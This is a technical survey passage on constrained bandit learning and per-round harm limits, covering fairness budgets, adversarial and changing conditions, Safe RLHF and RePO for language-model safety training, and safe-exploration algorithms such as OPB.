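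Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with settings chosen by trial. The task, taken from earlier work by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, was to help people attend court hearings by offering some of them a free ride or a travel voucher. Rides could go to 5% of people and vouchers to 20%. Both forms of help worked better in one of two groups of equal size, and Chzhen and colleagues say that without a fairness limit all the help would go to that group.

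Spending here helps people rather than harming them, so the group that the learner neglects loses out. With nearly equal shares, the best possible attendance rate was 46.9%. A looser limit, which allowed one group up to three-quarters of the rides, raised it only to 47.3%. Near-equality therefore lowered attendance only slightly in this simulation, though the gap between the groups was a modelling choice. With the best of three step sizes, the learner reached 45.9% under the tighter limit and 46.3% under the looser one, averaged over 100 runs of 5,000 people each, and kept to the spending limits.

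A comparison policy used the correct prices throughout but had to estimate how people would respond. It gave rides to 5.3% of people and missed the near-equality limit by a wide margin. As with the fixed price in the running example, correct prices were not enough without feedback.

Group limits of this kind require the learner to know each person's group before it chooses, which the law or missing data may prevent. They also don't protect smaller groups within A or B and, like any limit on a total, they don't control when the harm occurs.

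### When the order of arrivals is arbitrary

The methods above assume that people arrive at random from a fixed population. This assumption fails when a clinic's patients change with the seasons, or when applicants respond to the learner's earlier decisions. In *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, Sarkar and Sinha (2026) allow the features to arrive in any order, even one chosen to mislead the learner. They also drop the assumptions that the slack is known and that the budget grows in proportion to T. They still assume that mean reward and cost depend on the features in a fixed way that the regression method can represent.

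Their algorithm also uses SquareCB, applied to predicted reward minus priced cost. The price depends only on the total cost so far, $Q$:

$$\text{price} = \beta e^{\beta Q}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{8\sqrt{KUT} + 2B},$$

where $U$ bounds the total squared error of the regression predictions. Expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KUT}$.

An example from Slivkins and colleagues seems to rule this out. Suppose the first half of a run brings only people with medium rewards, and the second half brings either only people with high rewards or only people with low ones. A learner with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it in the first half, before any data show which case will follow. In one of the two cases, the learner's loss grows in proportion to T.

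The results are compatible because Sarkar and Sinha let the learner keep playing after the budget runs out. They use "violation" to mean total spending, which they bound by about $B\log T$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{KUT}$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that can spend the budget twice avoids the dilemma because it can use one budget in each half.

The bound gives little protection in the running example. Even if $U$ is only 1, the price would reach 2 only after about 30,000 harms, which is three times the number of rounds. Once its predictions were accurate, the learner would play bold almost all the time and cause more than twice the allowed number of harms. An operator could add a hard stop, but the regret guarantee would no longer hold.

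Sarkar and Sinha also study a benchmark whose costs are certain to stay within the limit in every round. For this benchmark, they bound the positive-part violation by order $\sqrt{KUT}$ up to logarithmic factors. If harms are all-or-nothing, only the null arm meets that standard. The benchmark is more realistic when costs are graded and a safe choice exists for everyone, as when a language model can decline a request.

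### Average safety in language models

A language model also faces a different case each time, with the prompt as the features and the response as the action. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one trained model scores each response for helpfulness and another scores it for harm. A harm score above zero means the response is unsafe. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero, using a weight on harm that rises and falls as in the earlier sections. The limit applies to the responses of the model in training, but its purpose is to produce a safe model rather than to limit harm during training.

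*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the weakness of this approach "safety compensation". If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second response is unsafe. Averaging also encourages excessive caution, because making a safe response safer can offset an unsafe one.

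Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), aims to keep every response at or below zero. It charges only for the positive part of the harm score:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max\{C(x,y),0\}\big],$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the helpfulness and harm scores of response $y$ to prompt $x$. As in Safe RLHF, a further term keeps the model close to its starting point. In each training batch, safe responses affect the model only through their helpfulness. For unsafe ones, the update combines helpfulness with a penalty for harm. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows with the average positive part and never falls, up to a fixed cap. An ordinary price update would be hard to justify here, because a positive part cannot be below zero, so no policy has slack.

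In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average harm score was already within the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average score did not make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with the method in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which trains a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. The tests used two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The shares of unsafe responses in the table come from two judges, the harm-scoring model and GPT-4, which assessed responses to mostly different prompts.

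| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average harm score | Unsafe, by harm score | Unsafe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | – | 6.24 | 56% | 76% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9% | 49% |
| Alpaca, stepwise | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19% | 41% |
| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 4% | 28% |
| Llama, before training | – | 7.51 | 58% | 78% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23% | 54% |
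| Llama, stepwise | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46% | 75% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 9% | 31% |

Safe RLHF kept the average score well below zero on Llama, yet 23% of the responses were unsafe by that score. The stepwise method had a different problem on Llama, because its average score was also above the limit.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing compensation. On Llama, RePO also had a much lower average harm score than Safe RLHF, and a stricter average limit might have achieved part of the improvement. The Alpaca results are more informative because the average harm scores were close, at −13.85 and −12.50, but RePO had less than half as many unsafe responses.

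RePO does not guarantee that every response is safe. GPT-4 still rated 28% and 31% of its responses unsafe, and the lower figures come from the same kind of harm-scoring model that guided the training. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so training can make unsafe responses rarer but cannot rule them out.

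## Budgets when rewards and costs change over time

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that each arm's mean reward and harm rate stay the same during the run. If these change, no algorithm that stays within a total budget can achieve a reward close to the benchmark in every case.

### Two possible futures

Immorlica and colleagues give a numerical example of the dilemma from the previous section, in which the second half of a run may bring high or low rewards. The learner has 10,000 rounds, a budget of 5,000, a null arm and one active arm that uses 1 unit of the budget each time it is played. The active arm earns 0.5 per round for the first 5,000 rounds. After that, it earns either 1 in every remaining round or 0 in all of them, and the learner doesn't know which.

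The benchmark is the best fixed mix, played until the budget runs out. If the arm later earns nothing, the best mix plays it from the start, using the whole budget in the first half and earning 2,500. If the arm later earns 1, the best mix plays it in half of all rounds, earning 1,250 in the first half and 2,500 in the second, for a total of 3,750.

The learner's only meaningful decision is how much of its budget to spend early. The table shows the learner's reward and its competitive ratio, which is the benchmark's reward divided by the learner's.

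| Spent in the first half | Reward if the arm later earns nothing | Ratio | Reward if the arm later earns 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 2.00 | 3,750 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 1.25 | 3,000 | 1.25 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 2,500 | 1.50 |

Spending 80% of the budget early makes the two ratios equal at 5/4. Spending more raises the ratio if the arm later earns 1, and spending less raises it in the other case. Choosing randomly doesn't help, because only the expected early spending matters.

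The learner can't avoid regret that grows in proportion to the length of the run, T. It minimises its worst-case regret by spending 3,750 early, and it then falls short by 625, or T/16, in both futures.

Better estimates would not solve this, because the learner lacks information about later rounds. Immorlica and colleagues point out that the bound holds even if the learner sees every arm's reward and cost for the current round before choosing.

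The loss is smaller when less of the reward depends on how the budget is used. Suppose that in the running example, only the bold arm's mean reward changes, going from 0.8 to either 0.4 or 1.0 at the halfway point. Playing the cautious arm throughout still earns 4,000 and leaves 500 spare harms in the budget. Each spare harm used on bold rounds adds 2 units of reward in the first half, and either 0 or 3 in the second. A learner that knew the change in advance could therefore earn at most 5,000 in the first case and 5,500 in the second. Using about 344 of the spare harms in the first half and the rest in the second earns about 94% of the best total in both cases, without knowing which change will happen.

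### Why more possible futures make it worse

Immorlica and colleagues extend the example to T/B phases of B rounds each. With the running example's numbers, there are ten phases of 1,000 rounds and the budget is 1,000. The active arm again costs 1 per round. Its reward per round rises by 0.1 each phase, from 0.1 in phase 1 to 1.0 in phase 10, but it may drop to zero permanently after any phase.

If the last phase with a reward is phase $n$, the best fixed mix plays the arm with probability $1/n$ and earns $50(n+1)$. This is 100 if rewards stop after phase 1 and 550 if they last to the end. Because $n$ is not known in advance, the learner has to save some budget for each later phase while still earning enough by the end of the current phase in case rewards stop there.

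The best compromise is to spend about 509 in phase 1, 127 in phase 2, 85 in phase 3, and so on down to 25 in phase 10. Each phase $j$ after the first gets the phase 1 amount divided by $2j$. The ratio is then 1.96 no matter when the rewards stop, and no other schedule has a lower worst-case ratio.

The reserves are proportional to $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \dots$, and the sum of these fractions grows like a logarithm. The ratio grows with the number of phases, at roughly half the natural logarithm of $T/B$, and is 4.2 with 1,000 phases. If the budget grows more slowly than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1, as $\sqrt{T}$ does, $\log(T/B)$ is proportional to $\log T$, which gives the lower bound of order $\log T$ on the competitive ratio.

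The difficulty comes from having both a deadline and the ability to save budget for later rounds. Immorlica and colleagues describe a result by Rangi and colleagues (2019) for a budget with no separate time limit. In that setting, every round uses at least a known minimum amount of the budget, so the learner can't skip rounds to wait for better ones. Regret can then grow more slowly than T even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily.

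### Guessing the right price

LagrangeBwK, the game between a procedure that picks arms and one that sets the penalty for cost, originally scales that penalty by T/B. For changing conditions, Immorlica and colleagues replace T with a parameter $T_0$ that depends on a guess of OPT, the benchmark's reward. With this change, LagrangeBwK nearly matches the lower bound.

With one budget besides time, the price-setting procedure has nothing left to choose, and the price stays at $T_0/B$ throughout. The best setting is about $\mathrm{OPT}/(2B)$, half of what the benchmark earns per unit of budget. There are two cases:

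- If the learner uses up the budget, its charges add up to OPT/2. It could have played the null arm and paid nothing, so an arm-picking procedure with low regret must have earned at least about OPT/2 in reward.
- If the budget lasts, the learner's reward after charges is close to the benchmark's or better. The benchmark mix pays at most OPT/2 in charges, so the learner again earns at least about OPT/2.

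With $d$ budgets besides time, the same argument guarantees a share of $1/(d+1)$.

The learner doesn't know OPT in advance. In the ten-phase example, the right price is 0.05 if rewards stop after phase 1, and 0.275 if they last to the end, in which case the learner should wait until phase 3. During phase 1 the two cases look identical. The algorithm therefore draws its guess at random between $\sqrt{T}$ and T, with every doubling equally likely. The number of doublings is proportional to $\log T$, and about one of them is right, so the expected reward is at least

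$$\frac{\mathrm{OPT} - \text{error}}{\tfrac12(d+1)\ln T}.$$

For one budget and 10,000 rounds, the denominator is 9.2. If the benchmark is 5,000, the bound guarantees a reward of only about 530 before subtracting the error from learning. If the hidden constant is 1, that error exceeds 5,000, so the bound doesn't guarantee any reward over 10,000 rounds.

An operator with a rough idea of OPT can raise the guaranteed reward by narrowing the range of guesses. If OPT is known to lie between 2,000 and 8,000, the denominator falls to 2.8 and the guaranteed reward roughly doubles, not counting the learning error.

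A random guess also makes single runs unreliable. In the ten-phase example, a guess of 2,500 sets the penalty on resource use at 1.25, which is more than the arm's highest reward, so the learner would end the run with almost no reward. Immorlica and colleagues give a second algorithm whose guarantee holds with high probability. It starts with a low guess, raises it as the data show that more reward was available, and restarts LagrangeBwK each time with a fraction of the budget.

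### A ratio of T/B

Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2023), in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, remove the guess for budgets that grow in proportion to T. Their algorithm is a version of LagrangeBwK in which the Lagrange multiplier can take any value between 0 and T/B. Its competitive ratio is T/B, up to an error of order $\sqrt{T}$. For these budgets, the ratio stays constant as T grows.

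Costs are at most 1, so a learner that plays any arm with probability B/T and otherwise skips has an expected cost of at most B/T in every round, no matter how conditions change. If it uses the arm with the highest total reward, it earns a fraction B/T of what playing that arm every round would earn with no limit on cost. Celli and colleagues show that their algorithm does about as well as this mix without knowing the best arm beforehand.

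In the two-future example, T/B is 2, and a learner that adjusts prices can fall short of the benchmark by that factor. It tries to spend B/T per round, so it plays the active arm in about half of the early rounds. If the arm then stops earning, the learner has a total reward of 1,250, while the benchmark has 2,500.

When rewards and costs come from fixed distributions, the same algorithm with the same settings also matches the earlier regret guarantee for LagrangeBwK, which needs one scale for stable conditions and another for changing ones. So an operator who is unsure whether conditions will change doesn't have to choose between two algorithms.

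In the running example, the ratio is 10, so the guaranteed share of a 5,000 benchmark is 500. The error term, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about 1,730. This is larger than the guaranteed share, so the guarantee becomes useful only after about 120,000 rounds at the same budget rate. The ratio is close to the 9.2 from the guessing method, but at lower budget rates, a ratio that grows with $\log T$ is better.

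### How the benchmark changes the result

All these ratios compare the learner with the best fixed mix. Immorlica and colleagues also consider the best dynamic policy, which is chosen with knowledge of the future and can change arms at any time. With a budget below $\sqrt{T}$, the ratio against it can be as bad as $T/B^2$. For example, with a budget of 25 over 10,000 rounds, the active arm might earn 1 per round in a single block of 25 rounds and nothing otherwise. The best dynamic policy plays that arm only in the block, while the learner has to spend budget to find the block, so the ratio is at least 16.

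The same problem arises when the learner observes features and is compared with fixed rules that use them. If the date is one of the features, a fixed rule can have perfect timing by playing the active arm only in the right block. Operators who include the date should therefore not expect a strong guarantee against the best rule when the budget is small.

The best single arm is too weak a benchmark for the opposite reason. In the worst case, every learner's ratio against it is of order K, and picking one arm at random and keeping it does about as well as any other strategy.

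Regret can again grow more slowly than T if conditions change only a little, or if the benchmark can no longer freely shift its budget to the best part of the run.

### Limited variation

Celli and colleagues measure change by comparing each round's distribution of rewards and costs with a fixed reference distribution, such as the average over the run. The distance for a round is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If these distances add up to $E$, the regret bound is $(3 + 3T/B)E$ higher than under stable conditions. With a fixed budget rate $B/T$, regret therefore stays sublinear if $E$ grows more slowly than $T$.

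This works best for short disruptions, such as a traffic spike or a burst of fraudulent clicks. In the running example, the multiplier is 33, so fifty rounds in which anything can happen add at most 1,650 to the bound, no matter how long the run is.

Slow drift is much harder for the theorem to cover. Suppose the bold arm's harm rate rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.30 over the run. Its average distance from its mean is 0.025, which adds up to 250 over 10,000 rounds and adds 8,250 to the bound. This total grows with the length of the run, so a longer run doesn't help. The learner may handle the drift well in practice, since it keeps adjusting its penalty on harm, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

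Celli and colleagues cite Fikioris and Tardos (2023) for settings between the stable and fully arbitrary cases. The competitive ratio in Fikioris and Tardos's guarantee moves smoothly from its stable-case value to its arbitrary-case value as the arms' expected rewards and costs fluctuate more.

### A spending plan

An operator can also decide in advance how much of the budget to use in each round. Advertising platforms such as Meta and Google do this by predicting how traffic will vary over a day or week and spreading an advertiser's budget accordingly.

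*No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* defines a benchmark based on this practice. A spending plan is a list of allowances $B_1,\dots,B_T$ that add up to $B$, and the benchmark's expected cost in round $t$ must be at most $B_t$. The learner may depart from the plan as long as it stays within the total. Regret against this benchmark is of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest allowance in the plan. For plans with very small allowances, a variant of the method has regret of order $T^{3/4}$. The results also cover benchmarks that depart slightly from the plan.

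For a learner that sees rewards and costs only after it acts, the benchmark is a single mix that must fit the allowance of every round, so an uneven plan is risky. In the two-future example, an even plan allows 0.5 per round, and the benchmark earns 1,250 or 3,750. Under the plan that looks like the best compromise in the table, which allows 0.8 per round in the first half and 0.2 in the second, the mix must fit the smaller allowance. It can then play the active arm only 20% of the time, and the benchmark earns 500 or 1,500. Low regret against such a weak benchmark is little evidence that the learner did well.

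An uneven plan helps when it follows predictable changes in the harm rate. Suppose the cautious arm's harm rate in the running example is 0.05 in the first half and 0.15 in the second, perhaps because of a flu season. A plan whose per-round limits match those rates allows exactly 1,000 harms in total, and the benchmark can play the cautious arm in every round for a total reward of 4,000. Under an even limit of 0.10 per round, the best fixed mix plays the bold arm in 40% of rounds and skips the rest, for a total reward of 3,200.

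The plan relies on the operator, rather than the learner, to make the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the learner can have low regret and still earn far less than was possible. Jiang and colleagues (2020) and Balseiro and colleagues (2023) build the plan from samples of earlier data, so the operator can at least check it against that data.

### Why a limit on the average is not enough

In the two-future example, only the reward changes. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, show that changing costs create a separate problem, even without a hard stop. Their learner's average cost may exceed the limit temporarily, but must come down to it in the long run.

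In their example, conditions in each round are either calm or dangerous, and the learner chooses a risky or a safe action without knowing which. The table gives the reward and the cost relative to the limit. (These labels are added here for illustration, and the original example is a plain matrix.)

| Action | Calm round | Dangerous round |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Reward 1, cost 1 below the limit | Reward 1, cost 1 above the limit |
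| Safe | Reward 0, cost 1 below the limit | Reward −1, cost 1 below the limit |

If at most half of the rounds are dangerous, the learner can play the risky action every time and still meet the limit on average. The best fixed mix in hindsight then earns 1 per round. If every round is dangerous, the best fixed mix plays each action half the time and earns 0.

An opponent can exploit this by making every round dangerous until the learner has played safe in at least a quarter of all rounds so far. The learner must eventually play safe that often, because otherwise its average cost would stay above the limit. The opponent then switches to calm rounds until half of all rounds so far have been calm, and starts again.

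At the end of each calm period, the risky action would have met the limit throughout and earned 1 per round. The learner's average is at most 7/8, because it played safe while the danger lasted. This gap recurs at the end of every calm period, so average regret does not converge to zero.

A general result by Mannor and colleagues shows that if a share $q$ of the rounds is dangerous, the learner can still guarantee an average reward of $1-q$ while meeting the limit. At $q = 1/2$, that is 0.5, half of what the hindsight benchmark earns. Mannor and colleagues also prove that for a single limit, no strategy can guarantee more in general.

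Their analysis also implies that the problem disappears if only rewards change and the benchmark must keep its average cost within the limit over the whole run, because the set of acceptable mixes then stays the same however the rewards change. In the two-future example, such a benchmark can play the active arm at most half the time, and the learner can match it by playing that arm with probability one half each round. The impossibility in that example arose because the benchmark could spend its whole budget early and then stop.

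### A benchmark that meets the limit in every round

Later researchers responded by restricting the benchmark further. As *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) explains, they compare the learner with actions that satisfy the constraint in every round, instead of on average over the run. For a bandit, the benchmark is then the best fixed mix $\pi^*$ whose expected cost is at most $\tau$ in every round.

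To see why this helps, let $e_t(\pi)$ be the amount by which a mix's expected cost in round $t$ exceeds $\tau$. Suppose the learner charges itself a price $\lambda_t$ for any positive excess. The benchmark never exceeds the limit, so it never pays. A learner with low regret on reward minus charges therefore satisfies

$$\sum_t r_t(\pi_t) - \sum_t \lambda_t \max\{0, e_t(\pi_t)\} \;\ge\; \sum_t r_t(\pi^*) - \text{error},$$

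where $r_t(\pi)$ is the mix's expected reward in round $t$. Moving the terms around shows that regret plus the learner's total charges is at most the error. Low regret follows at once. The violation must be small too if the price rises steeply as violations accumulate, because the charges would otherwise become too large. The designer has to limit how steeply the price rises, since the error grows with the price.

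The argument fails for a benchmark that meets the limit only on average. Such a benchmark exceeds the limit in some rounds, and an opponent can make this happen when the price is high. The benchmark's charges can then be large, so matching its reward after charges no longer guarantees a high reward.

*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and positive-part violation of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), it reduces the problem to ordinary online learning on a sequence of substitute costs, and an earlier method had allowed violation of order $T^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the violation bound from about 1,000 to about 100. *Breaking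 the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving $O(\sqrt{T})$ Static Regret* (2026) aims for cumulative violation below $\sqrt{T}$ without increasing the order of regret.

Most of this work concerns learners that choose a point from a continuous convex set and get much richer feedback than bandit learners do. Sarkar and Sinha's bound on positive-part violation, from the previous section, is closer to the bandit case, but it allows only the features to change arbitrarily.

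### How much weaker the benchmark becomes

When a harm limit applies in every round, a single bad period can restrict how often a fixed mix plays the bold arm for the whole run. Suppose the bold arm's harm rate in the running example alternates between 0.05 and 0.45 every 100 rounds, so its average is still 0.25. If the limit of 0.10 applies on average, the best fixed mix plays the bold arm 25% of the time and earns 5,000. If the limit applies in every round, the mix can play the bold arm only 12.5% of the time and earns 4,500.

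The loss can be much worse if the cautious and bold arms are both certain to cause harm in even one round. The benchmark then has to skip at least 90% of all rounds, and it can earn at most 800 by playing bold in the other 10%. A learner could easily beat that benchmark and still perform badly.

The limit on the benchmark should apply to harm rates, because limiting the harms that occur would leave the benchmark almost no choice but the null arm, as in the previous section. In the running example, the learner sees only the harms, which are noisy measurements of the rates. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) addresses such noisy observations.

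*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses an intermediate benchmark, which must stay within the budget rate over every window of K rounds (K is not the number of arms here). Setting K = 1 gives the every-round benchmark, and with K = T the impossibility result applies again. Regret can be sublinear if K grows more slowly than T. In the alternating example, every window of 200 rounds contains 100 rounds at each harm rate, so the benchmark is again 5,000.

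### What this means for the choice of limit

When rewards and costs are stable, a limit on the policy's expected cost in each round allows as much expected reward as a total budget. When they change, the budget allows more, but only to someone who can predict the changes. The two-future example shows how much the prediction is worth:

| Approach | Reward if the arm later earns nothing | Reward if the arm later earns 1 |
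|---|---|---|
| Total budget with perfect foresight | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total budget without foresight, 3,333 spent early | 1,667 | 3,333 |
| Limit of 0.5 on expected cost in each round | 1,250 | 3,750 |

Spending 3,333 early gives the best worst-case ratio against perfect foresight, 1.5. Compared with the per-round limit, it earns 417 more in one future and 417 less in the other. So a learner that can't forecast gains much less from a budget than one with perfect foresight. An operator with a good forecast should choose the budget and write the forecast into a spending plan. An operator without one loses little by holding the learner to a steady rate, which also limits spending in each round.

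A per-round limit also has a weakness when costs change, because the learner detects a rise in harm only after some of the harm has occurred. Suppose the limit is 0.10 harms per round, and the cautious arm's harm rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.25 after 5,000 rounds of play. If the learner averages over all past rounds, the average takes another 1,667 rounds to pass the limit, and in those rounds the learner causes about 250 more harms than the limit allows. If it averages over only the latest 200 rounds, the average passes the limit after about 50. The shorter window makes the estimate noisier, so the learner needs a wider safety margin when conditions are stable.

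*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that the safety constraint is unknown but fixed. The learner satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability and competes with the best safe action in hindsight. For linear constraints, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the constraint can change without warning, past data cannot establish that an action is still safe. The operator then needs another assurance, such as a known bound on how fast harm rates can rise or an action that remains safe under all conditions.

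## Keeping a limit in every round

Under a per-round limit, a learner needs evidence that a choice is within the limit before it makes that choice, because it cannot make up for a breach by spending less later. How much evidence it needs depends on what the limit applies to:

| The limit applies to | Best permitted choice in the running example | Reward per round | What the learner needs before it starts |
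|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's expected cost, at most 0.10 | Three-to-one mix | 0.5 | One arm known to be safe |
| The chosen arm's expected cost, at most 0.10 | Cautious arm | 0.4 | A known relation between the arms' costs, or earlier data |
| The harm that occurs, with probability at most 1% | Null arm | 0 | A bound on how widely costs vary |

The first two levels differ in whether the learner's random draw counts as protection. Under the three-to-one mix, a person faces a harm probability of 0.10 before the draw. After it, the probability is 0.25 if they got the bold arm and 0.05 if they didn't. An operator who may have to justify the bold arm to the person who got it should apply the limit to the arm instead of the policy.

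The last row has a similar ambiguity. If the 1% takes into account the learner's random choice between playing and skipping, the learner can play the cautious arm in one round out of five and skip the rest, earning 0.08 per round. With all-or-nothing harms, this version of the limit is the same as a policy-level limit of 0.01.

### Mixing unknown arms with a safe one

For the policy-level limit, Pacchiano and colleagues propose an algorithm called Optimistic-Pessimistic Bandit, or OPB. It needs one arm whose reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$ the operator knows, with $c_0$ below the limit $\tau$. The null arm will do. Each round has four steps:

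1. For every other arm, compute the average reward, the average cost and a confidence width $\beta = \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')/n}$, where $n$ is the number of plays so far and $\delta'$ is a small error probability.
2. Add one width to the average cost, which gives a pessimistic cost. Add $\alpha_r$ widths to the average reward, which gives an optimistic reward.
3. Among all mixes whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$, find the one with the highest optimistic reward.
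4. Draw an arm from that mix and record its reward and cost.

The width has to be about $5.4/\sqrt{n}$ for the intervals to hold throughout the running example with probability 95%. As long as they hold, every mix the learner uses is within the limit, including the first.

The printed algorithm gives an arm with no plays a width of zero, which doesn't account for how harmful the arm might be. The first play is safe only if the implementer makes the learner assume a cost of 1 until it has data, which limits the unknown arm to a probability of 0.10.

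This share grows slowly as the learner collects data. When the learner mixes the cautious arm with the null arm, the cautious arm's share is 0.10 divided by its pessimistic cost. That cost stays at 1 for the first 33 plays, which take about 330 rounds. It is 0.32 after 400 plays, which gives a share of 31%, and 0.16 after 2,500 plays, which gives a share of 63%. It would fall to 0.10 only after about 11,750 plays, which is more plays than the run has rounds.

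Over 10,000 rounds, with random variation smoothed out, OPB plays the cautious arm about 4,500 times and the bold arm about 75 times. It earns roughly 1,900 and causes about 250 harms. Playing the cautious arm in every round would earn 4,000 and also meet the limit, but the learner cannot establish this in time.

Most of the delay comes from the width formula, which assumes that outcomes vary as much at a harm rate of 5% as at 50%. With intervals designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the learner needs only about 880 plays of the cautious arm to show that its harm rate is below 0.10, at the same error probability. If the learner tested only that arm, this would take about 1,500 rounds. The safety guarantee holds with any valid intervals, so an operator should replace the published ones when harms are rare, though the regret proof would then need reworking.

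Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on four arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Averaged over 10 runs, the cost stayed within the limit and the reward approached the optimum. Regret grew as they lowered the limit from 0.8 to 0.2, even though the best arm met every limit.

### What a small slack costs

The learner's pessimism about cost can exclude the best mix. Suppose the three-to-one mix has an average confidence width of 0.05. Its true cost is 0.10, but the observed average may be one width too high and the learner then adds another, so its pessimistic cost can reach 0.20. The learner can still use a diluted version, with a share $\eta$ of the best mix and the rest on the safe arm. If $w$ is the average width, this share is at least

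$$\eta = \frac{\tau - c_0}{\tau - c_0 + 2w}.$$

With the null arm as the safe arm, $\eta$ is one half, so the diluted mix earns 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The usual regret proof for optimistic learners requires the chosen option to look at least as good as the true optimum. A diluted mix does not automatically pass, so OPB inflates the reward widths until it does. The required factor is

$$\alpha_r = 1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}.$$

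For the null arm, $\alpha_r$ is 21, so the learner explores as if its reward estimates were 21 times as uncertain as its cost estimates. Regret is at most of order $\alpha_r\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and this bound depends on $1/(\tau-c_0)$ through $\alpha_r$.

In their 2020 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues used the simpler factor $1 + 2/(\tau-c_0)$, which does not depend on the safe arm's reward. With the cautious arm as the safe arm, the factor is 41 under the 2020 formula and 25 under the new one. Both formulas give 21 for the null arm, which earns no reward.

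The full bound, with its constants, is about 101,000 for the running example, when the benchmark is only 5,000. It falls below the benchmark after about 6 million rounds. The lower bound in the same paper is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{(K-1)T}}{27},\ \frac{1-r_0}{21(\tau-c_0)^2}\right\},$$

or about 5 in the example. So the theory says very little about how much reward the per-round limit must cost at this length. It is more informative about very small slack. If $\tau-c_0$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, regret has to grow in proportion to T, and no algorithm can learn its way out.

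If the operator knows that an arm is safe but not its exact reward and cost, Pacchiano and colleagues have the learner play only that arm until its estimates of both are good enough. The loss during this phase is of order $\log(T/\delta)$ times $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$, where $\delta$ is the error probability for the run. For the cautious arm, this is about 2,900, ignoring constants. An operator who has a null arm can avoid this phase by using it as the safe arm.

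### Safe sets when the limit applies to the arm

When the limit applies to the chosen arm's expected cost, the learner cannot make an unknown arm acceptable by mixing it with a safe one. It must show that the arm is safe before playing it. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that this is impossible if the arms are unrelated, because playing the safe arm gives no information about the others. A learner that starts with only the null arm certified as safe would play it for all 10,000 rounds and earn nothing. It could earn the 0.4 per round in the table only if it already had evidence that the cautious arm was safe.

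An earlier study could supply that evidence. If 5% of its trials caused harm, about 180 trials would be enough to put a 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate below 0.10. Those trials would cause about nine harms and would need protections other than the per-round limit, such as consent and close supervision.

The alternative is a known relation between the arms. Amani and colleagues (2019) and Moradipari and colleagues (2019) studied arms whose expected cost is an unknown weighted sum of their features, as in the linear model for budgets. Playing a safe arm can then reveal something about an arm the learner has not tried. The learner keeps a confidence set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of plausible weights and chooses only from the pessimistic safe set,

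$$\left\{x : \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}_t} \langle x, \mu\rangle \le \tau\right\},$$

where $x$ is an arm's feature vector and $\langle x,\mu\rangle$ is its cost under the weights $\mu$. An arm is in the set if even the worst plausible weights keep its cost within the limit.

A treatment with an adjustable dose shows how the set grows. Suppose the bold treatment can be given at any dose $x$ from 0 to 1, with expected reward $0.8x$ and expected cost $0.25x$. The cost is now a graded measurement instead of a yes-or-no harm. The learner knows only that the expected cost is proportional to the dose and at most 1 at full dose. It can therefore start at a dose of 0.10, where the expected cost is at most 0.10.

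If the average cost at that dose is 0.025, with a confidence width of 0.015, the cost at full dose is at most 0.40, and any dose up to 0.25 is safe. With the same width at a dose of 0.25, the bound at full dose falls to 0.31, and doses up to 0.32 are safe. As the estimates improve, the largest dose known to be safe approaches the true maximum of 0.40, which earns 0.32 per round.

A dose of 0.10 has the same expected reward and cost as a 10% chance of the full dose, but only the reduced dose meets the arm-level limit. The regret proof requires that every arm can be scaled down in this way, so that each point on the line between the safe action and any other action is also an action. Drug doses often meet this requirement, but a choice between surgery and medication does not.

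Cost must also be predictable along the line. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, small doses of each are little help in predicting the effect of the combination. Pacchiano and colleagues note that, for general nonlinear costs, some safe actions may be impossible to explore safely.

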